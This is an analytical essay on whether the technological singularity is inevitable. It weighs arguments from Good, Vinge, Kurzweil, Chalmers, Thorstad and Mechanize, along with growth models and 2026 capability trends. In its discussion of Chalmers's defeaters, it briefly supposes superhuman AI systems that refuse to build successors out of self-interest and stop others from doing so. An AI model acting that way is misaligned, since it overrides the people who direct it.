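# Is the singularity inevitable? Technological pressure, human wishes and the possibility of refusal

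## What would arrive, and what "inevitable" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human drives further progress, so that people can no longer foresee or control the changes. The reasoning is that people make technology by thinking, so a system that thinks better than people should make technology faster, and could also make better versions of itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is a system far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some writers hold that the singularity must come sooner or later, while others hold that it cannot happen or that people could stop it. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly would arrive and what "must" means.

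### Three versions of the singularity

The basic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. The result would be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable successor. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the first such machine existed, but he considered it only "more probable than not" that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

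For Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who gave the singularity its name, the essence of the event is greater-than-human intelligence from any source, more than machines designing machines. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four possible sources, which are computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. After it, he thought, the old models of human affairs would stop working, and nobody living before it can say much about what follows. Shanahan (2012) illustrates the same difficulty with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. People share a planet with lions but not a form of life. A mind that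 a human-level machine had engineered as its own successor would be even harder to understand.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2024) describes the singularity as a merger, in which very small machines connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and give people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He expects machines to match people by 2029 but puts the singularity at around 2045, by extrapolating a long exponential fall in the price of computing. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, summarised the reasoning for the later date in his 2005 book. It reported that the expansion of human intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count, whereas by the mid-2040s the world would produce, every year, a billion times more computing capacity than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil uses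 "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too large to grasp beforehand. He does not expect infinite rates of change, and he thinks that people will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt.

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a stricter sense in which something does go to infinity. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines merely think faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules this out, but that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits,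 and that speed and intelligence could both increase a great deal before reaching them. He reserves the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the gain in speed.

These differences matter in any discussion of refusal. An enforced worldwide ban on brain implants would prevent Kurzweil's merger, but Good's explosion could still happen. A similar ban on machines that design machines would prevent Good's explosion, though Vinge's event could still come about through biology. Anyone who calls the singularity inevitable therefore has to say which event they mean.

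### Four claims and one word

The sentence "the singularity is inevitable" can cover any of four claims, which need quite different evidence:

1. The singularity is possible.
2. If it is possible, it will happen.
3. It will happen by a certain date.
4. It will take a certain form, for example a merger with machines, or a world in which machines no longer need people.

Vinge kept these apart better than many of his readers. He granted that the singularity might prove impossible. Perhaps single neurons compute far more than most researchers assume, in which case the computers of 1992 fell short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion), and hardware would level off before a singularity could begin. But he flatly asserted that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because whoever gave up an advance would only leave it to a competitor. He was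 less sure what form it would take. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that because people trigger this one, they have some freedom to set the initial conditions and make the result less hostile, though it is hard to know which changes would help.

Whether a singularity is inevitable is a separate question from when it would arrive. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will predictably be at her destination after five. A missed date is thus weak evidence against eventual arrival. The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine Good expected, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast of a singularity by 2021, which he later withdrew, also failed. Neither failure is strong evidence about what will happen by 2100.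 Similarly, a forecaster who gets the year right has not shown that nobody could have prevented the event.

In the sense that matters for refusal, an event is inevitable if it happens whatever the people concerned choose to do. This is a much stronger condition than high probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that the world's governments and laboratories press on, in which case the singularity is certain, and a 10% chance that they stop, in which case it never comes. The singularity then has a probability of 90%, but it is not inevitable, because stopping would prevent it. The 90% is a forecast of what people will decide, so it would be odd for those same people to cite it as proof that they have no decision to make.

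Whether the singularity is inevitable also depends on whose choices count. A single company may be unable to prevent it, since another company can carry on, while all governments acting together may have several ways to do so. Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. This is the stronger claim, that governments could not prevent the singularity even jointly, and it needs better support than the observation that one government alone could do little.

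Even if the singularity is inevitable, deliberating about it can be worthwhile, because its date and form may still be open. A ten-year delay or a safer design may be worth a great deal to the people who get it. Fatalists are therefore mistaken to conclude that there is no point in deliberating about something that will happen anyway. Vinge, who used the avalanche comparison, believed in inevitability but was not a fatalist.

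### Chalmers's argument and its escape clause

Chalmers's paper contains the most explicit version of the case that superintelligence will come, and its qualifications matter here. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human (roughly AGI). "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

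1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers chose conservative time scales. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so "before too long" also means within centuries, perhaps with one more added. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put its chance of arriving before 2100 at over one half.

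He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the emulation would be an AI. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. His case for the second premise relies on "extendible methods", which their users can easily improve. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, because a better copy of a person is still only that person. A learning algorithm probably is, because whoever reaches human level with it can refine it or train it for longer.

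The third premise, Good's explosion, assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised this objection, and Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already require each step to be at least a fixed size. He is right as a point of logic, but he agrees that a critic may still question whether a machine that achieves a step of that size can always build another that does.

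All four lines include the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He reasons that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, so defeaters are either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war, a runaway nanotechnology accident or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when people don't want AI or AI+ to be built. They may be disinclined to build it themselves, more so as the event comes closer, or some may prevent others from building it by legal, financial or military means.

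Human choice enters the argument through these motivational defeaters, which Chalmers thinks are the likeliest kind. He also thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Defeaters can appear on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. In the last stage, the motives that count may no longer be human ones. The AI+ systems might themselves decline to build successors, either because they were designed to or because they judge that successors would not serve their interests, and they might also stop others from trying. People who want to refuse would therefore do well to do it early. In the discussion of defeaters, the word "inevitable" appears only in a reply Chalmers imagines from an enthusiast, who says that one AI+ that greatly values building greater ones would be enough to make a singularity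 inevitable. Chalmers allows that this may be correct if that system is the first of its kind, but if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to keep it in check.

After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought the escape clause left it empty. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he reported that Chalmers, when asked what a defeater was, mentioned more or less anything that people or nature could put in the way, which reduces the argument to saying that something is true unless it is false. In the printed paper, however, a hard ceiling on intelligence, or returns that shrink as in the 21% example, would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater. So Chalmers does commit himself to the claim that the capacity for superintelligence lies within human reach. But Pigliucci's complaint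 still largely holds for the question of inevitability, because the clause sets aside the cases in which people decide against superintelligence. The argument could be sound and superintelligence might still never come, simply because people did not want it.

Some readers overstate Chalmers's conclusion. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, begins by crediting him with a "compellingly simple argument for inevitability of the singularity". Prinz's considered reading is milder: superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable, because its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are, including natural disasters and lack of motivation. He also argues that Chalmers proves too much. On this argument, if we should expect superintelligent beings, they have probably already existed and run simulated worlds. Simulated people would outnumber the others, so we are probably simulated.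 Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them, and if they didn't, disease, weapons or environmental ruin might.

Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, unobserved, and collect the statistics afterwards, so a simulated world would pose little danger to them and they would have little reason to end it. On ordinary self-destruction he says only perhaps so, perhaps not, and he is content with the limited conclusion about a world without defeaters. The exchange about simulations is rather fanciful, and the argument here doesn't depend on it. Prinz's remark about likelihood matters more, because a forecast requires an estimate of the chance of defeaters. Chalmers himself says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude them, so the evidence for that estimate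 has to come from history and politics.

### The completion conjecture, with numbers

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture offers a more general reason for thinking that refusal only postpones a technology. It holds that so long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Which research gets funded this decade affects only when and in what order those capabilities arrive, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort suffices.

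Bostrom does not present this as a law, and he names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people worked at it. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continued, and lasting refusal would be an example of this. The condition could also fail because research as a whole stops. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in a particular way, or at all. With a self-improving machine, the step from having it to using it may be small, since the owner of a working system need only leave it running, but it is still a separate step.

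Suppose that the singularity is possible, and that each year, if nobody has yet built the machine that starts it, there is a 5% chance that somebody will. (The 5% is only an illustration.) The chance that fifty years pass without it is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 8%. After a hundred years it is 0.6%, and if the yearly chance never changes, the chance that nobody ever builds the machine is zero.

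If restraint strengthens so that the yearly chance shrinks by a tenth every year (5%, then 4.5%, then 4.05%), the chance that nobody ever builds the machine is about 60%. Most of the danger falls in the early decades. The table adds two cases in between.

| Yearly chance that someone builds it | Unbuilt after 50 years | Unbuilt after 100 years | Never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 0% |
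| Constant 2.5% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5%, shrinking by a tenth each year down to a floor of 0.5% | 55% | 43% | 0% |

Permanently halving the yearly chance delays the outcome but does not prevent it. The world reaches the 8% mark after about a hundred years instead of fifty. Restraint that lowers the yearly chance for two decades and then holds it at a low level does not prevent the outcome either, although someone who lived through the first century of it could easily mistake it for success. The chance of "never" is above zero only if the yearly chances, added up over the whole future, come to a finite sum. That sum is 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or one half, for a chance that starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, but it is infinite for any constant chance above zero, however small.

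The model leaves out Bostrom's condition that research continues. If there were also a 0.5% chance each year that technological civilisation collapsed for good, then even with a constant 5% annual chance of building the machine, it would never be built in about 9% of possible futures, though few people would call that a refusal.

So whether the singularity is inevitable in the long run depends on whether people can do anything that makes the yearly chances shrink fast enough and for long enough. Restraint must keep growing stronger to have a chance of holding forever. This could be harder than the table suggests, because Bostrom bases his conjecture on the idea that neglected technologies become easier to develop over time. Suppose this alone would raise the yearly chance by 5% of its value each year. For the chance to shrink by a tenth each year anyway, restraint would have to cut it by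 about 14% a year, and rules that never became stricter would lose ground from the second year on.

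## Whether exponential growth overrides human choice

Kurzweil thinks that technology improves along a curve that wars, slumps and individual decisions hardly disturb. If he is right, restraint has nothing to work on, however strict it becomes. He calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns and set out his reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). As an argument about choice, it runs:

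1. Progress feeds on itself, because people use the tools of one stage to build the tools of the next.
2. Every particular method eventually runs out, but another then replaces it, so growth as a whole goes on.
3. The curve has already run through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century.
4. Therefore people's choices do not bend it.

Kurzweil states the first two premises explicitly. The third rests on his main chart, which plots the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 US census. He calculates that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He finds it remarkable that such chaotic competition produced so smooth a curve. He comes closest to stating the conclusion when he writes that people "would have to repeal capitalism and every visage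 of economic competition" to stop the progression.

### Three kinds of growth

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W) and the computing power that a dollar buys (V). He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people add to W at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW, so W grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. He then adds spending on computation, N, so that dW/dt = cNW. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate of W keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth.

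The exponential x = x₀e^(kt), which solves dx/dt = kx, is finite at every date, and so is the double exponential. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the technological singularity, as many of its proponents describe it, is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

To reach infinity, a quantity has to grow at a percentage rate that rises with its own size. This is hyperbolic growth:

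dx/dt = k x^(1+a), with a greater than zero.

The solution is x = x₀ / (1 − a k x₀^a t)^(1/a). At t = 1/(a k x₀^a), the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. With k = 0.05, a = 1 and x₀ = 1, that happens in year 20. An exponential curve with the same starting value and the same initial growth rate, 5% a year, has grown only 2.7-fold by then.

The third kind is the S-curve, or logistic curve, in which growth slows as the quantity nears a ceiling K: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). The table compares all three, with a ceiling of 10 for the S-curve.

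| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 40 | 4.5 | 7.4 | – |
| 100 | 9.4 | 148 | – |

After ten years the S-curve is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. With a higher ceiling, the two curves would stay close for longer. A good exponential fit so far is therefore weak evidence that growth has no ceiling.

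Hyperbolic growth is much more extreme. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. No physical quantity can become infinite, so an equation of this kind must stop applying before the date at which it predicts infinity.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, recounts a well-known example. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois found that two thousand years of human population growth fitted a hyperbola. On this curve, the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The researchers were half joking and knew that the trend would end. It ended almost at once, with annual growth peaking at 2.2% in 1963 and falling to 0.9% by 2023. The trend had continued through centuries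 of plague and two world wars, but growth slowed because couples chose to have fewer children. Famine and crowding had little to do with it, since people were living longer than before.

### Whether progress keeps feeding on itself

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the rate of growth after that. His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He does not think machine researchers would escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

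Computer chips are the most important case for Kurzweil. Between 1971 and 2014, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, for a total increase of about two-million-fold. Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom Thorstad cites, found that the research effort behind this growth rose eighteen-fold. In Kurzweil's equation, the growth rate is proportional to N. If research effort is a fair measure of N, the growth rate should also have risen eighteen-fold, but it stayed the same. This doesn't refute Kurzweil outright, because he tracks the price of computing rather than the number of transistors, but it suggests that the extra resources he expected to accelerate growth were needed just to keep it steady.

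Still, research difficulty rose much more slowly than the chips improved. It rose eighteenfold over a two-million-fold gain, so each tenfold improvement required about 1.6 times as much research to keep up the pace. This means that difficulty rose as x^b, with b about 0.2. If machines do the research, and their effective effort rises with their capability as x^m, then dx/dt = k x · x^m / x^b, which gives hyperbolic growth with a = m − b when m exceeds b. Growth is exponential if m and b are equal, and its percentage rate keeps falling if m is smaller. The figure of 0.2 comes from chips and could be far higher for AI research. But diminishing returns prevent hyperbolic growth only if difficulty rises at least as fast as machine effort.

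Economists have reached the same conclusion with more careful models. Commenting on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader cites Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who show that hyperbolic growth can arise despite strong diminishing returns if AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad's paper replies that he never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to demand a strong argument from the other side, and that he was writing about machine intelligence, not the economy. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing, because runaway growth in either requires machines that can supply the labour for further progress.

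Whether they can supply all of it is a harder question. Thorstad points out that if one-tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Mines, chip factories and power stations are obvious candidates for the slow tenth. Another commenter objects that the inputs to AI can replace one another, so a developer short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that need less. Such substitution works better for software than for electricity. Faster thinking may shorten the time needed to design a power station, but a construction crew still has to build it.

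Thorstad also doubts that faster hardware brings proportionate gains in intelligence. Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rose in step with hardware, Thorstad remarks, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. But this argument depends on which scale is used. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Walsh makes the general point that growth that is exponential on one scale of intelligence is linear on a logarithmic one. Thorstad replies that anyone who thinks the wrong measures were used should supply one that does grow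 exponentially. When he wrote, he thought nobody had.

Walsh expects machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years of his writing, but he does not expect runaway improvement. He thinks that advocates of the singularity confuse getting better at a task with getting better at improving. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but it was people who slowly improved deep learning, not the speech recognition systems. He adds that people also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. His argument is good for speech recognition programs but weaker for systems that write software and run experiments, which AI companies were using in their own research by 2026.

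### Whether a new method always arrives

Kurzweil knows that single technologies follow S-curves. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. His second premise is that a new method takes over each time, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did in computing. Based on those four successions, Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, would put the chance of a fifth at five in six and the chance of three more in a row at about 62%, which are good odds but far too uncertain to be a law.

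He expected the next method to be three-dimensional circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers do now stack transistors and chips on top of each other, but they don't make them from nanotubes. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who helped invent the current standard transistor design. She expects the number of transistors in a package to keep rising exponentially until about 2030. She also says that the cost of each transistor has risen in the latest generations, which is a problem for a law about how much computing a dollar buys.

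Kurzweil has a defence against this kind of shortfall. In his model, if he has underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, machines match it about nine years later than he predicts. If he has underestimated it by a factor of a billion, the delay is still only about 24 years. The arithmetic is right, and it explains his confidence in his dates. But it covers only errors in his estimate of how much computing power is needed. If the growth rate falls, the delay can be of any length.

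Outside computing, the evidence for a general law is thinner. Kurzweil lists milestones from the first cells to the internet, finds that they come ever closer together, and reports the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which would produce this pattern even if progress were steady. For example, Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. The fifteen other lists don't help much, since their compilers also looked back from the present.

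The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, even doubts that progress has sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and an 80% fall in child mortality in industrial countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computers and the birth-control pill. The comparison shows that the speed of technology as a whole depends on what one counts, though his list is as selective as Kurzweil's and predates the recent advances in AI.

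Nordmann also warns against applying a growth curve from one field to another. Between 2002 and 2006, the rate at which people could send messages to a computer using brain signals rose from 2 bits a minute to 40. Enthusiasts extrapolated from this and expected the method to be as fast as speech by 2020. They overlooked how intensely users had to concentrate to send each bit, which faster electronics would not have changed.

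### Where the curves stand in late 2026

The best-known answer to Thorstad's demand for an exponential measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It puts the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly seven months since 2019. If that acceleration continued, growth would be faster than exponential. Later estimates are more moderate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time.

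METR has since estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements are therefore unreliable at the top of the curve, where the three kinds of growth differ most.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put OpenAI's newest model at 167. Since the 2024 speed-up, the index has risen at a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year. On this measure, progress is faster than it was in 2023 but has not kept accelerating.

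Growth would be hyperbolic only if AI's work on AI made each round of progress faster than the last. According to Anthropic's figures, this work is shifting to machines quickly. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent at most before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

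Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, is unconvinced. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index partly supports him, since it rose no faster while Claude went from writing almost none of the code to most of it. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks is one possible explanation. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller still if the rest includes checking what Claude did. But the same arithmetic could favour Anthropic later, because a share of 90% would allow a tenfold speed-up. Any effect on the index would also be delayed, since a new model takes months to train. So far there is good evidence that machines are taking over research work, but little evidence that progress has begun to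 compound as a result.

Investment has been growing too. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before. At that rate, their spending would exceed the present output of the entire world economy within about ten years, so the rate has to fall. Electricity is another constraint. The largest AI data center in operation draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Some of the recent progress came from this rapid rise in spending. As the rise slows, how much the curves flatten will depend on how far better algorithms and cheaper chips can make up for it.

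### From a trend to a necessity

Even if every curve had held perfectly until now, that would not show that people's choices cannot bend them, because the curves record what people chose. Moore's law is the clearest case. Nordmann argues that it predicted the development of chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to stay on schedule. The industry's success in meeting its own target does not make that target a law of nature. Similarly, the $725 billion is a set of budgets that the boards of four companies approved and could cut next year. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 were small decisions of this kind.

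The wars and depressions show only that the curve can survive disruption while people still want what it delivers. During the Second World War, governments wanted computing badly and paid for it, and Kurzweil's own chart includes a British code-breaking machine. The Depression made people poorer, but nobody was trying to stop calculating machines. These episodes do not show what would happen if a large part of the world wanted the growth to stop, because that did not occur in the period the chart covers.

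Growth has ended where people stopped paying for it, as happened with travel speed. Two centuries ago nobody could travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets then replaced one another as the fastest way to travel, as Kurzweil's second premise requires, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on 26 May 1969. Nobody beat that in the following fifty-five years. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes this partly to politics and partly to physics, since going much faster costs more than almost any government would spend. The two causes are hard to separate, because a bigger budget might have bought more speed, but voters and governments had other uses for the money.

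Kurzweil's own explanation of his curve also depends on human decisions. He writes that the main force behind technology is economic, and that intelligent machines will come out of millions of small advances, each of which paid for itself. His forecast therefore holds only if people keep finding such advances worth buying and remain free to sell them. In his remark about repealing capitalism, he concedes this condition but claims that nobody could bear the consequences of changing it. This may be true, but it is an argument about competition, which the smoothness of the curve does not strengthen. He also doesn't treat every technology as unstoppable. He rejects giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, but he supports a rule under which engineers would refuse to build machines that can reproduce themselves in the natural environment. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose models allow explosive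 growth, likewise count regulation among the things that could prevent it.

The kind of growth does affect how much a given act of restraint achieves. Suppose some event halves x on the earlier curves with k = 0.05, such as the loss of half the world's AI computing capacity, and growth then resumes under the same equation. This delays the exponential curve by about 14 years, whenever it happens. On the hyperbolic curve, halving x doubles the time remaining, which adds ten years if it happens in year 10 but only one year if it happens in year 19. A single setback therefore delays hyperbolic growth less the later it comes, whereas ending the work itself, which reduces k to zero, stops exponential growth at any time and hyperbolic growth at any time before year 20.

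## Whether the order of invention is fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. If it is correct, the decisions behind the growth curves matter little, since somebody would have made each invention anyway once earlier ones had made it possible. Most historians of technology reject this strong version. The historian Thomas P. Hughes proposed a milder theory, technological momentum. He argued that people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that changing it becomes much harder once they have built industries, careers and habits around it. Many cities in the American West, for example, grew up around the car, and their residents would now find it hard to give up. Chalmers's argument gave one reason for refusing superintelligence early, which is that machines may later share in the decision.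 Momentum is another reason, because refusal becomes harder with time, though not impossible.

### The argument from the tech tree

The strong version still has defenders. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim that people will end up with much the same inventions, in much the same order and by much the same route, whatever they now choose. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their argument runs:

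1. Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and several people often make it at once.
3. Societies without contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. So there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and people's choices affect at most when they find it.

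Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces the idea of a "tech tree" to *Civilization*, a 1980 board game that later inspired a popular computer game. In the computer game, players decide which branch to research first, and real prerequisites leave similar freedom. If two unrelated lines of work each lead through three inventions in a fixed sequence, people can still make the six inventions in 20 different orders. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to Mechanize, argues that defences against cyberattacks need not come after better attacks, just as nobody has to build bigger arrows before building bigger shields.

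In addition, prerequisites determine only how early something can be invented. Lenses made the telescope possible, but nobody had to build one. So the claim that people will soon build whatever they can build depends on the second and third premises.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Barnett and colleagues give good examples of independent invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found that aluminium could be made by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern and thought that discoveries made only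 once were the ones that needed explaining. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) cites a study by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled several lists into 1,546 cases and found that inventors looked almost interchangeable.

So the world would still have had cheap aluminium if Hall had given up chemistry. But this does not show that a society that refuses an invention will get it anyway. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, stresses that scientists work within a community and constantly exchange ideas, so even "independent" discoverers have much in common. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten teams each have a 10% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. It falls to 61% if one team drops out, and to zero if all ten do. Simultaneous invention is evidence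 that losing one team makes little difference, but a successful refusal would remove all or nearly all of them.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that if the prize is large enough, some team will always remain. This may be true, but it does not follow from two people having had the same idea. It is a claim about competition, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe has developed into a theory of how rivalry selects technologies.

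Multiple discovery is also rarer than the famous cases suggest. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of examples show only that it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects are beaten before they are finished. A later study of a nearly complete database of protein structures found a rate of 2.9%. The rate for American patents was only about 0.02%, even if every formal dispute over who invented first was a true case of simultaneous invention. The figures for papers and patents are not strictly comparable, because scientific teams can share credit and, as INSEAD Knowledge notes, technological invention happens under quite different institutions.

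Clancy uses the rates for papers to estimate how likely someone else is to publish an idea that a researcher abandons. If the chance is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But people look much harder for discoveries that they expect to matter. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge is fairly secure, but that its finer details could have turned out differently.

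Superintelligence is surely part of the trunk, since Good explained in 1965 why it would matter. The low average rates therefore give little reason to hope that people will overlook it. But important ideas have more potential discoverers because more people want them, so the yearly chance of discovery would also fall if far fewer people were willing to look.

### Late inventions and missing ones

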